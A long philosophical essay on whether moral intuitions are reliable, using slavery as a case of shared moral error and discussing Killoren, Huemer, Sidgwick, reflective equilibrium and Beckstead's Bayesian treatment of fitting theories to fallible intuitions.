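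Killoren (2010), in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement*, doubts that ignorance of the facts explains much of white Southerners' acceptance of slavery. Anyone in the South could see that slaves married and spoke English, and slaveholders witnessed cruelties that people today can only imagine. Many white Southerners did believe that black people were childlike, but enslaving them would have been wrong even if that had been true, just as it is wrong to enslave children. Killoren is partly guessing about what slaveholders believed, but if he is right, their mistake was at least partly moral.

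Self-interest probably contributed a great deal to white Southerners' support for slavery. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, condemned slavery and wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just. Over the next fifty years, cotton made slavery far more profitable. In 1836 James Henry Hammond, a South Carolina planter, told Congress that slavery was the greatest blessing Providence had given the South. These are only two men, but historians generally agree that white Southern opinion hardened in this period.

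Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, because most white Southern families owned no slaves and many of them still defended slavery. Some hoped to buy slaves one day, and even the poorest ranked above slaves. Upbringing mattered too. Jefferson observed that children watched their parents rage at slaves and learned to do the same. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) about a mistress who had never had a slave before him. At first she treated him kindly and began teaching him to read. Her husband told her to stop, and after some time as a slaveholder she opposed Douglass's reading more fiercely than her husband did. If Douglass judged her correctly, being a slaveholder made her moral judgment worse even though she was already an adult.

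Slavery always had critics. Aristotle reports that some people thought it contrary to nature and unjust because it rested on force. In the fourth century the bishop Gregory of Nyssa argued that nobody could put a price on a being made in God's image. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest to their fellow Quakers that appealed to the Golden Rule. They pointed out that Europeans at sea feared being captured and sold in Turkey, and asked how buying Africans was any better. Enslaved people also objected, through argument, escape and revolt. They made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860, so the Southern consensus on slavery existed only among free people.

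Like the story Nathan told King David, the Germantown protest applied a principle its audience already held to a case they had not thought about. Some slaveholders already judged slavery wrong but lacked the will to give it up. In 1773 the Virginian politician Patrick Henry wrote to a Quaker that he kept slaves because living without them was inconvenient, and that he could not justify it. Killoren suggests that slavery may have seemed wrong to many people who practised it, or would have if they had let themselves think about it. Henry's letter fits that suggestion, but Hammond's speech does not, unless Hammond was insincere.

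### Social power and moral ignorance

Cameron's *A Feminist Defense of Moderate Moral Intuitionism* (2014) draws on feminist philosophers to explain how errors shared by a whole society escape notice. Marilyn Frye observed that people constantly mark and announce one another's sex, and that they come to feel viscerally that nothing matters more than this distinction. Cameron treats that feeling, at least sometimes, as a moral intuition, because it seems self-evident to the person who has it. That person may check it by asking friends, but they grew up with the same feeling.

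Margaret Urban Walker adds that communities, rather than individuals, maintain the standards by which people decide who is credible and what counts as knowledge. A mistaken belief can therefore influence the tests that might have exposed it. Cameron cites Elizabeth Anderson's example of early IQ tests. When girls scored higher than boys, the testers removed sections on which girls did better and added questions on which boys did better. Adam Smith's observers, who mistook wealth for virtue, were in a similar position, because nearly everyone they might have consulted made the same mistake. Walker recommends that communities examine their own sources of authority and invite criticism from people with different viewpoints.

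Cameron thinks this creates a dilemma for intuitionists. If they test suspect intuitions against other intuitions, those may be corrupt too, and the test relies on coherence where their theory calls for foundations. If they test suspect intuitions against something else, such as God's will, that standard becomes the real foundation of their ethics.

His reply begins with Michele Moody-Adams, who denies that growing up in a culture can by itself make a healthy person unable to know that a practice is wrong. She argues that cultures are not forces that act on people, because people create them and pass them on. A culture also needs members who can exercise judgment, so one that destroyed this capacity would not survive. People who seem unable to know better are often showing "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. One example is a shopper who suspects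 that slaves produced his sugar and avoids asking.

Cameron derives a test from this, by which an intuition is more trustworthy if it tends to make a culture flourish than if it tends to make it decline. He admits that the test is hard to apply. It is also hard to apply without moral assumptions. Athens and Rome lasted for centuries and did very well by most measures of wealth and power. A critic can say that they did not really flourish because so many of their inhabitants were slaves, but that assumes the moral judgment that slavery keeps a culture from flourishing. Moody-Adams's argument also leaves room for a large blind spot, since people can have excellent judgment in general and still share an error about one subject.

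Cheshire Calhoun distinguishes normal moral contexts, in which most people share the relevant moral knowledge, from abnormal ones, in which only a small group has acquired it. People outside that group may not be to blame for their ignorance, though it can still be appropriate to reproach them. Cameron argues that if people remain responsible for their moral beliefs, social pressure cannot have made their intuitions hopelessly unreliable. This resembles the theological argument that sinners must know right from wrong because God justly blames them. Calhoun's distinction weakens Cameron's argument, because where people are not to blame for their ignorance, we cannot infer from their responsibility that they could have known better.

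George Sher raised the worry that a person's moral outlook may contain an error that has been there from the start and spoils every attempt to correct it, and Cameron accepts that this worry remains. The Germantown settlers offer some reassurance, since they lived in a society that accepted slavery and still recognized that slavery was wrong. But the errors that dissenters have exposed do not show that they have missed none.

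### Unrecognised catastrophes

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He counts wrongdoing as a moral catastrophe if it is serious, it happens on a large scale, and many members of society are responsible for it. His argument assumes moral realism.

Williams gives two reasons. The first is that nearly every other society has had terrible blind spots. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much more they had to make, and we are no better placed to see how much we have left. Williams thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

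This induction does not support a general distrust of moral judgment, because it relies on our own judgment that the Romans were wrong. The argument works best for someone who thinks people can recognise many moral truths but usually miss some important ones.

His second reason is that there are so many ways to go wrong. A society may be mistaken about which beings matter, what harms them, how to punish, or how much it owes to the poor or to future people. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not catastrophic. Her confidence that none of the 15 is catastrophic should be

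0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is.

Williams's figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the same blind spot produces all 15 errors or none, the probability of at least one stays at 5 per cent. If no two errors can occur together, it rises to 15 × 5, or 75 per cent. Williams says many of the possible errors do exclude each other. For example, courts cannot on the whole be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But errors can also share a cause, as slavery and colonial conquest both drew on contempt for foreigners. The true probability could therefore be above or below his figure, though it would be small only if the errors overlapped a great deal.

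Caution does not help much, because mistakes are possible in both directions. A country that avoids unjust wars may fail to rescue people from tyrants. Williams therefore recommends learning faster and keeping policies easy to change. He warns against measures like the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but the states never ratified it. Williams would accept large sacrifices for faster progress, including some loss of privacy, though he concedes that those measures might also be wrong.

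### What combining judgments can correct

One way to learn faster might be to pool many people's judgments. How well this works depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose there is a correct answer to the question of what percentage of their income the well-off ought to give to the poor. Each judge's estimate differs from it by a bias b, which all the judges share, and by random error with standard deviation s. If their random errors are independent, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

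b² + s²/n

The second term is noise, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The first does not shrink at all.

If self-interest makes everyone's estimate 10 points too low and random error has a standard deviation of 20 points, a single judge will typically be wrong by about 22 points (the square root of 10² + 20²). The average of a hundred judges will typically be wrong by about 10.2 points, and the average of a million by about 10.

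The same holds for yes-or-no questions. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved that if judges are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of judges grows. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time.

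Now suppose nobody knows which kind of judges they are. There is an 80 per cent chance that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that some common bias has lowered them all to 40 per cent. The majority of 101 is then right with probability

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.79

Adding judges cannot raise the majority's chance of being right above 0.8, because when the judges share a bias, a larger crowd only makes it more certain that the majority will be wrong. The same limit applies to moral judgments collected from thousands of strangers online. Counting the votes doesn't reveal the bias either, because the judges will split about 60 to 40 whether or not they share one.

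Adding judges with different biases reduces error more than adding judges who share the same bias. If the poor set the correct share of income 10 points too high and the well-off set it 10 points too low, the biases cancel in an average of equal numbers of each. Real biases may not cancel exactly, but even partial cancellation helps. A society that listens only to slaveholders about slavery loses this benefit, so there is a statistical reason to follow Walker's advice to seek out other viewpoints.

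### What disagreement proves

People who agree on a moral question may all be wrong, so their agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. Disagreement, however, limits how accurate people can be on average. If a yes-or-no moral question divides them 60 to 40, either 60 or 40 per cent of them are right. At least 40 per cent are therefore wrong, which is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's limit of 45 per cent. Some individuals may be far more reliable than the average, but the split does not show who they are.

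Killoren asks whether disagreement could show that consulting one's intuition is no better than tossing a coin. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, describes the view he defends as the claim that moral intuitions are correct more often than not. The argument against it that he takes most seriously runs roughly as follows:

1. If intuition is better than a coin toss, some of my moral intuitions carry weight as evidence.
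2. Other people's intuitions carry as much weight as mine, unless there is a reason to discount them.
3. There is no such reason if I correctly regard those people as judging at least as well as I do.
4. Most of the people who judge at least as well as I do have the intuition that slavery in the American South was permissible.
5. So if intuition is better than a coin toss, I should think that slavery there was probably permissible.

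Since the conclusion is intolerable, anyone who accepts the premises has to stop trusting intuition. Killoren is unsure about the fourth premise, which counts everyone who has ever lived. The human population has grown so much since 1800 that opponents of slavery may be in the majority even if everybody before then accepted it. He also finds it hard to show that slaveholders were worse judges without assuming that slavery is wrong. Nor were they clearly inconsistent. A slaveholder who thought it wrong to enslave his own mother might have been unable to say what made her different from the women he owned, but many people also treat the tram and footbridge cases differently without being able to say why.

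He therefore attacks the third premise, which philosophers call the Equal Weight View. In one example, a watchmaker's watch says 11:56, and a psychologist shows him a watch by an equally good maker that says 11:50. But the psychologist guessed the time, then searched through tens of thousands of watches until he found one that matched his guess. The watchmaker can reasonably go on trusting his own watch, because the psychologist would probably have found a match whatever the time was.

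Killoren thinks that biological or cultural evolution can select people's intuitions in a similar way. He imagines two tribes, each struck by a disease. The disease in Lisa's tribe kills everyone with the intuition that slavery is permissible, and the disease in the other tribe kills everyone with the opposite intuition. When Lisa visits the other tribe, she finds that everybody approves of slavery. Their agreement is little evidence that they are right, since the disease there ensured that she would meet nobody who disapproved. Yet the disease in her own tribe gives her no reason to doubt herself, because it only let her survive with the intuition she already had. Killoren accepts the odd consequence that a member of the other tribe who knew all the same facts could be equally justified in continuing to think slavery permissible.

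The story differs from real life because a disease that kills people leaves the survivors' intuitions unchanged, whereas upbringing forms people's intuitions. If Lisa would have approved of slavery had the other tribe raised her, her own intuition seems to reflect local custom more than reliable judgment. In a footnote, Killoren concedes that there may be a compelling argument against intuition if the process that gave him his view of slavery usually produces the opposite view. Learning from one's elders seems to have been such a process, at least for much of history.

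A simpler reason to give slaveholders' intuitions less weight is that they had a stake in the answer, like a defendant's relatives on a jury. We can know this without assuming that slavery is wrong. The reason doesn't apply to everyone who accepted slavery, but it removes some of the people whom the fourth premise counts as equally good judges.

Killoren says only that two popular objections to intuition fail, and he does not claim to have shown that intuition is more reliable than chance. Even a small advantage over chance would be useful. If 10,001 independent judges were each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But moral judges who learned from the same parents, preachers and books are far from independent.

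### Whether moral change is self-correction

Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that if societies correct their errors over time, their history might provide evidence for intuition that a single generation cannot. He observes that values almost everywhere have moved over the centuries towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has made slavery illegal, women have gained the vote, and about half of all countries have become democracies since 1800, when there were none by modern standards.

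Huemer thinks that realists can explain this trend and debunkers cannot. Genes change too slowly to explain changes such as the end of racial segregation in the American South in the 1960s. Genes that make people liberal when they are rich and secure would not explain the trend either, because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure and still oppressed everyone else. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but that would not explain why torture and wars of conquest also lost favour. Saying that the culture changed only restates what needs explaining. The changes also fit together as parts of one outlook, so explaining each one separately would make the pattern a coincidence.

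He compares ethics with science. Early societies had very different accounts of how the earth formed and what caused disease, but they have gradually converged on better ones. If liberalism is roughly true and people have some ability to recognise moral truth, their values should converge in the same way.

Hopster (2019) replies in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that realism fits the history less well than Huemer suggests, and that antirealists have better explanations than they have noticed. Influence between countries is an obvious candidate. After Britain ended its own slave trade in 1807, it used treaties and its navy to press other countries to do the same. Colonies inherited European laws, and weaker states often imitate stronger ones. Abolition in forty-nine countries is therefore not forty-nine independent pieces of evidence against slavery. Astronomers in Japan and Egypt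 also learned from astronomers elsewhere, but they can check what they learned with a telescope.

Self-interest can also explain several changes at once, which weakens Huemer's point about coincidence. When poor men and then women gained the vote, they had reason to support further laws that protected people like them. Trade gave nations a stake in one another's survival. Wealth may matter without any special gene, since a whole population that no longer fears hunger has less to gain from plunder than a few secure aristocrats surrounded by rivals. These explanations are speculative, and none clearly accounts for everything Huemer describes. But he has not ruled out a combination of them, which would not require any moral truth.

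A further objection is that we call the change progress only because it led to the views we now hold. Suppose that every country had become more warlike instead. Philosophers would see that pacifism had slowly declined and that the changes fitted together, and they would conclude that humanity was learning that conquest is good. Both histories would have a consistent direction, coherence and worldwide spread, so these features cannot show which one led to the truth.

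Huemer has a good answer to this. The warlike philosophers' values would favour their own group and justify seizing other people's land, as we would expect from the biases that evolution and culture produce. Liberal values mostly oppose such biases. Huemer is screening a whole society's values in the way he earlier proposed screening intuitions, and this works better for some changes than for others. A former slave's belief in equality matches his interests, but many British campaigners against slavery had nothing to gain by ending it. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay the owners £20 million in compensation, at the taxpayers' expense. Historians disagree about how profitable the sugar colonies still were, so abolition may have gone against British interests less than it seems. Even so, it is better evidence of self-correction than the spread of democracy, from which most voters expected to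 benefit.

But societies can be slow to correct shared moral errors. Aristotle's opponents objected that slavery rested on force, and it remained legal in much of the world for more than two thousand years afterward.

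## Building a theory from fallible intuitions

The critics of slavery corrected some moral convictions by relying on others, such as the Golden Rule. Moral philosophers who think human judgment is only partly corrupt have to work the same way. They disagree mainly about how many ordinary convictions to keep.

### Ross and Prichard

W. D. Ross kept nearly all of our moral intuitions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not injuring people. One duty can outweigh another, and Ross offered no formula for deciding which does in a given case. Huemer quotes his remark that the plain man's main moral convictions are "knowledge from the start", so it isn't the role of philosophy to prove or disprove them.

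Ross allowed for error. He compared the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people to a scientist's observations, some of which turn out to be illusions. But he thought we should reject a conviction only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. This test would not remove an error that fits everything else a person believes. Many educated slaveholders, for example, had made their approval of slavery consistent with their religion, politics and view of history.

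Ross's Oxford colleague H. A. Prichard thought it was a mistake even to look for a proof that we ought to do what we ordinarily think we ought to do. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he advised anyone who doubts an obligation to put himself in the situation, or imagine it vividly, and then use his moral capacities to judge it. This is sensible advice for someone who has decided not to repay a debt because of a clever argument. But if his moral capacities are faulty, he will repeat the same mistake however vividly he imagines the situation.

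### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), was much harder to satisfy. He found ordinary moral opinion loose, shifting and often contradictory, but Sidgwick thought it might still yield some clear principles, and he spent eight chapters looking for them. He held that a claim that seems self-evident reaches the highest available certainty only if it meets four conditions:

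1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with everything else that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody whose judgment one has equal reason to trust denies it.

Sidgwick uses codes of honour and etiquette to show why the second condition is needed. People often see at a glance what is honourable or polite, as clearly as they see what is right, yet the final authority on these matters is usually just custom and opinion. We can generally find rules in other people's moral codes that seem equally conventional, and Sidgwick infers that our own code probably contains some too.

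He complains that many writers treat a conflict between basic rules as a puzzle they can put off. He thinks such a conflict proves that at least one of the rules needs a qualification, and the qualified rule may no longer seem self-evident. He defends the fourth condition on the grounds that if two people contradict each other, one of them is wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person's mind than my own, comparing our judgments should leave me neutral, at least for a time.

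Most common maxims fail these tests. Nearly everybody agrees that people should keep their promises when the rule is left vague, but they disagree about whether a promise still binds someone if the other party obtained it by deceit, has since died, or would now suffer if it were kept. A rule with enough exceptions to satisfy everyone is no longer obviously true.

Sidgwick wanted principles that were neither mere common opinion nor circular statements such as "one ought to do what is right." He thought he had found a few. The most important for his utilitarianism was that one person's good is no more important than anyone else's. He inferred from this that each of us ought to care about another's good as much as our own. It is doubtful that this passes his tests, because many thoughtful parents deny that they owe a stranger's child as much as their own. Sidgwick also found it reasonable for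 a person to put his own happiness first, and he admitted that he could not fully reconcile the two principles. If the conditions are strict enough to exclude most errors, too few principles may meet them to settle what the sheriff should do.

### Reflective equilibrium

Scholars disagree about how Sidgwick meant to support utilitarianism. In *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, Skelton (2010) contrasts two interpretations. Peter Singer thinks Sidgwick derived utilitarianism from self-evident propositions, while John Rawls thinks Sidgwick argued that it explains and fits common-sense morality better than its rivals do.

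Rawls's interpretation makes Sidgwick's method resemble his own. Rawls introduced the term "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that he had already advocated essentially the same method without the name. It has four steps:

1. Start with your moral judgments, and set aside any that you made hesitantly, or while you were upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. Rawls calls the rest considered judgments.
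2. Look for general principles that would explain these judgments and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise whichever seems less secure.
4. Continue until the principles and judgments fit together.

One of Singer's examples shows what this involves. A man on his way to a lecture passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He could save the child, but he would muddy his clothes and miss the lecture. According to Huemer, most people share three intuitions:

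- It is seriously wrong to leave the child to drown.
- It is not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief.
- It makes no moral difference how conspicuous a person's suffering is.

The philosopher Peter Unger argues that people judge the pond and the famine differently because the child's suffering is more conspicuous. If he is right, the three intuitions are in tension. Singer and Unger give up the second. Huemer points out that a sceptic might suspend judgment rather than give up any of them, because Singer and Unger's solution has the startling consequence that keeping most of one's income is morally comparable to murder.

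In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person considers only her own judgments and the principles that fit them with the least revision. She might keep the second intuition just because she feels surest of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that in wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers every other set of principles she could plausibly adopt and the philosophical arguments for and against them. She would have to think about what utilitarians and defenders of property rights say about the duty to help. She should also look at the evidence on whether aid works, since an argument for giving may depend on it.

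The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that reflective equilibrium is morally conservative. A person who makes the fewest possible changes to her moral views will probably end up close to where she started. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from the narrow form to the wide form to head off this complaint. The move helps because a slaveholder seeking wide equilibrium would have to consider the Germantown settlers' argument, though he could still reject it after careful consideration.

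The first step also protects only weakly against corruption. It removes judgments that people make in a bad state of mind, but corruption is a lasting condition. A person can be calm, confident and disinterested while repeating a prejudice she learned as a child. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy class, observes that none of Rawls's filters excludes a judgment because of its source. In 1951 Rawls required that a considered judgment not come from consciously applying a principle, but he later dropped even that requirement.

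### Coherence among bad judgments

Early critics thought these problems were fatal. R. M. Hare complained in 1973 that Rawls made the correctness of a moral view depend on whether his readers agreed with him. In 1974 Singer suggested that many of our judgments about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that a group once needed to survive. If so, he thought, a theory is no better for matching them. Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that holding a moral conviction firmly makes it no more credible than fiction, and that one coherent set of fictions is no better than another.

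Brandt is right that coherence cannot create credibility where there is none. If twenty independent intuitions each multiply the odds in favour of a principle by 1.2, together they multiply the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Twenty verdicts from a judge whose verdicts do not depend on whether the principle is true would leave the odds unchanged. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept this. Baumberger and Brun hold that reflective equilibrium requires a coherent position in which enough of a person's commitments also have some credibility that does not come from their coherence.

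Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is not enough to make a moral view reasonable. They imagine a person one of whose considered judgments is that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could adjust his other judgments and principles until they all fitted this one. He has followed the method perfectly, but his view is as unreasonable as when he started. Anyone who tries to exclude him by requiring reasonable starting points has to explain what makes them reasonable, and that explanation, rather than the search for coherence, will account for most of what makes a moral view reasonable.

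The usual reply is that every inquiry starts from what seems true. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Even logic may depend on adjusting rules and judgments to fit each other. Nelson Goodman, whose account of reasoning influenced Rawls, argued in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by checking that they fit the inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by checking that they fit the rules.

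Brandt's own proposal shows how hard it is to avoid starting from moral intuitions. Instead of relying on them, he wanted to ask which moral code people would support if they were rational and knew all the relevant facts. Psychologists could help answer that. But Brandt would still need to explain why anyone should obey that code, and if the explanation is that it just seems right, he is relying on an intuition.

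This reply defends the use of intuitions in general, and it has the same limits as the defences of self-trust, such as phenomenal conservatism. The random killer's critics can agree that he must start from something and still object to his starting point.

### Huemer's screening rules

Huemer thinks that intuitionists should screen their starting points more aggressively. He rejects the assumption that people who rely on intuition must end up near common-sense morality, as Ross and Prichard did. He proposes four rules:

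1. Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together well, and do not put great weight on any single one.
2. Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are peculiar to your own culture, or that favour your society's practices over those of other societies.
3. Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped people reproduce, particularly if they do not fit your other intuitions.
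4. Distrust intuitions that favour you over other people.

The fourth rule implies that a well-off person should distrust her intuition that giving nothing to famine relief is not seriously wrong. This gives us a reason to resolve the pond puzzle as Singer and Unger do. The method of least revision would not give us this reason, because it takes into account how strong an intuition is but not where it came from.

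Huemer expects his rules to overturn most conventional sexual morality. People have strong feelings about homosexuality, polygamy and incest between consenting adults, but some of these attitudes vary with time and place. Ancient Greeks were less hostile to homosexuality than Americans are, and imperial China accepted polygamy. Other attitudes, such as the horror of incest, have a plausible evolutionary explanation. Huemer concludes that an initial feeling against such conduct is not serious evidence that it is wrong. He would keep general principles of benevolence and respect for others, which also apply to sex.

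Huemer also praises Singer's treatment of infanticide. Singer argued that newborn babies lack a right to life, and tried to explain away the common reaction that killing them is monstrous. His reasons were that evolution would have made people protective of babies, that babies look helpless and sweet, and that Plato, Aristotle and Seneca all approved of killing deformed infants. But the first two reasons apply equally well to the intuition that it is wrong to torture a baby for fun, which Singer and Huemer both surely accept. If we discount every intuition with a suspicious origin, we will lose some true ones, and we can recover them only by their fit with other intuitions.

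Huemer's second rule is also awkward for dissenters. In 1688 a white Pennsylvanian who approved of slavery would have had to discount that intuition because it favoured his own society's practices. But a Germantown settler who opposed slavery would have had to discount his intuition too, because few of his neighbours shared it. The settlers took a better course and followed the Golden Rule, which nearly everyone around them accepted. Huemer's first rule supports the same choice, so his rules work best when people apply them together and look for a conviction more widely shared than the one in dispute.

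### Whether abstract intuitions are safer

Huemer adds that an intuition's reliability depends partly on how general it is. Concrete intuitions, which concern particular cases such as the pond, tend to arouse strong feelings. Evolution and culture have probably influenced them too, since both favour fairly specific behaviour. Our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning, and our culture has clear rules about whom one may marry but none about the general basis of rights. Emotion and upbringing are therefore less likely to have shaped intuitions about abstract principles.

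People often accept a generalisation because it fits the typical cases that come to mind. Huemer's example is the principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems obviously true until one imagines two assassins firing at the same informer. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him if the first had missed. Most people then readily drop the principle. Huemer thinks that principles of middling generality, such as "adultery is wrong", are specific enough for prejudice to affect them and general enough for people to overlook exceptions.

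He trusts formal intuitions most. These restrict what an ethical theory can look like without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that two acts that are exactly alike in every non-moral respect must also be morally alike. Self-interest and local custom seem unlikely to have produced such intuitions.

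Huemer answers the worry about overlooked exceptions by noting that people resist counterexamples to formal principles. Stuart Rachels described a series of lives in which the first is a year of ecstasy, the second is two years of slightly less intense pleasure, the third is four years of slightly less again, and so on to an immense stretch of barely noticeable pleasure. Each life seems better than the one before, but the last seems worse than the first. People call this a paradox rather than simply give up the principle that "better than" is transitive. Huemer takes this resistance as a sign that they have an insight into the nature of betterness and have not just surveyed some typical cases.

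The history of set theory is a reason to doubt this. Huemer himself mentions an intuitive but false axiom, which states that for any property, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. The axiom seemed to follow from what a set is, and no group gained anything by believing it. When Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it in 1901, people called that a paradox too, even though the axiom was false. Resistance to counterexamples may therefore show only how attached people are to a principle.

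Some of Huemer's formal principles are also less neutral than they look. One is that adding something valuable to a situation, without making anything in it worse, always improves it. If an extra person whose life is barely worth living counts as something valuable, this principle settles a disputed question about whether it is better for more people to exist.

Huemer acknowledges that formal intuitions cannot produce a complete ethical theory, but he thinks they might overturn a common conviction. Suppose a driver can get two dying passengers to hospital in time only by running over a child. Most people think he must not do it, although it would save one life on balance. They seem to accept that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a slightly greater benefit for others. Now imagine two acts that each harm someone in one of these ways. The first takes one unit of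 welfare from Ann and gives Ben two, and the second takes one unit from Ben and gives Ann two. Each act is wrong, and it seems a safe formal principle that if two acts are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. Yet doing both would leave Ann and Ben each one unit better off.

That formal principle fails if it concerns acts done on their own. Suppose a doctor has two drugs that would each kill a patient if given alone but will cure her if given together. It is wrong to give either drug alone but right to give both. Huemer also states a more careful principle, on which doing both acts is wrong if the first is wrong and the second is still wrong given that one does the first. The drugs are not a counterexample to this principle, because once the patient has had the first drug, the doctor should give her the second. But a defender of the common conviction can similarly reply that taking one unit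 from Ben may be permissible once he has gained two at Ann's expense. Huemer lists a reply of this kind and offers his argument only as an illustration, so the argument does not yet refute the conviction that the driver must spare the child.

### Fitting a theory to noisy judgments

A theorist who accepts that some intuitions are mistaken has to decide how many intuitions a good theory may contradict. Beckstead (2013), in a philosophy dissertation, treats this as the problem scientists face when they fit a curve to measurements. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point. But if the measurements contain errors, the curve will fit those too and will usually predict new points badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A straight line that misses several points may be closer to the truth.

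In ethics, we fit theories to intuitions the way scientists fit curves to measurements. Beckstead takes this comparison literally and applies Bayes' theorem. How much a person should believe a theory depends on its prior probability (how plausible it was before she considered the intuitions) and its likelihood (how probable those intuitions would be if the theory were true). The more error she expects in the intuitions, the more she should rely on the priors.

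Suppose that a simple theory agrees with eight out of ten moral verdicts and a complex theory agrees with all ten. Each verdict has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. If the complex theory is true, all ten verdicts are correct, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰. If the simple theory is true, eight are correct and two are mistaken, which has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2². Dividing the first by the second gives

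(0.8 / 0.2)² = 16

so the verdicts favour the complex theory by 16 to 1. The simple theory can still be the more probable of the two, but only if its prior was more than 16 times as high.

The eight verdicts on which the theories agree cancel out, so the ratio depends only on the two they dispute. The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions about those two.

| The two contested verdicts | Ratio in favour of the complex theory |
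|---|---|
| Each has a 20% chance of error, independently | 16 to 1 |
| Each has a 40% chance of error, independently | 2.25 to 1 |
| They have a 20% chance of error, but are either both right or both wrong | 4 to 1 |
| They come from a known bias and are no better than chance | 1 to 1 |

In the last row the contested verdicts carry no information, and the priors alone decide between the theories.

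The third row matters for how philosophers argue, because they often support a counterexample by inventing variations on it. Someone might say that a theory that fails on all the variations has missed a whole section of the curve. Beckstead replies that rereading a compass set to lean in one direction will not reveal where north is. Likewise, if one cause makes a hundred similar verdicts all right or all wrong together, the ratio is still 4 to 1, the same as for a single verdict. He therefore thinks a few counterexamples of the same kind are weak evidence against a theory that does well elsewhere, and that several different kinds are much stronger evidence.

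Beckstead thinks a counterexample can sometimes be enough to reject a theory. Average utilitarianism, for example, holds that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Derek Parfit imagined a hell where everyone suffers terribly, and a second hell with the same people plus many others who suffer slightly less. Average utilitarianism implies that the second hell is better because its average is higher. Nearly everyone is confident that adding miserable lives makes things worse, and people who found the theory attractive were probably thinking of happy lives and had not noticed what it implied about miserable ones.

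The size of the prior also depends on how the complex theory came about. Ten cases allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of yes-or-no verdicts, and a philosopher who keeps adding exceptions until her theory fits could have matched any of them. If she initially gives the simple theory the same probability as all 1,024 of these theories combined, one for each set, and considers them equally likely, then the one that fits has a prior 1,024 times lower than the simple theory's. The verdicts favour it by 16 to 1, so the simple theory is still ahead by 1,024 / 16, or 64 to 1.

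Ross could reasonably object that he did not build his list of duties this way, because people recognised duties of gratitude and fidelity long before philosophers started inventing test cases. But he left the weighing of those duties to judgment in each case, which gives his theory a lot of room to fit whatever verdicts people already hold. Beckstead thinks that someone who already values simplicity, and is torn between a pluralist theory like Ross's and a simpler one, should move towards the simpler one if she learns that moral error is more widespread than she had thought.

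### Where the priors come from

Beckstead says that priors depend on background information, standards such as simplicity, and basic hunches about which theories are likely to be true. A hunch that a moral theory is plausible looks much like an intuition about a general principle. Beckstead also says that judgments about principles, like judgments about cases, are less reliable than most people believe. Relying more on priors therefore helps only if the priors are less corrupt than the verdicts they replace. Another danger is counting an intuition twice, once in the prior and again as data.

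Simplicity is harder to justify as a guide in ethics than in science, even though it might seem safer than moral intuitions because it is not a moral idea. Scientists have some reason to prefer simple theories, since overfitted ones have often failed against new measurements. Moral philosophers can also test a theory on new cases, but only against more intuitions. Beckstead notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin deeply distrust simplicity as a standard in ethics, and he does not try to settle the question. If Ross was right that an assortment of unrelated things matters morally, a preference for simple theories is one more source of error.

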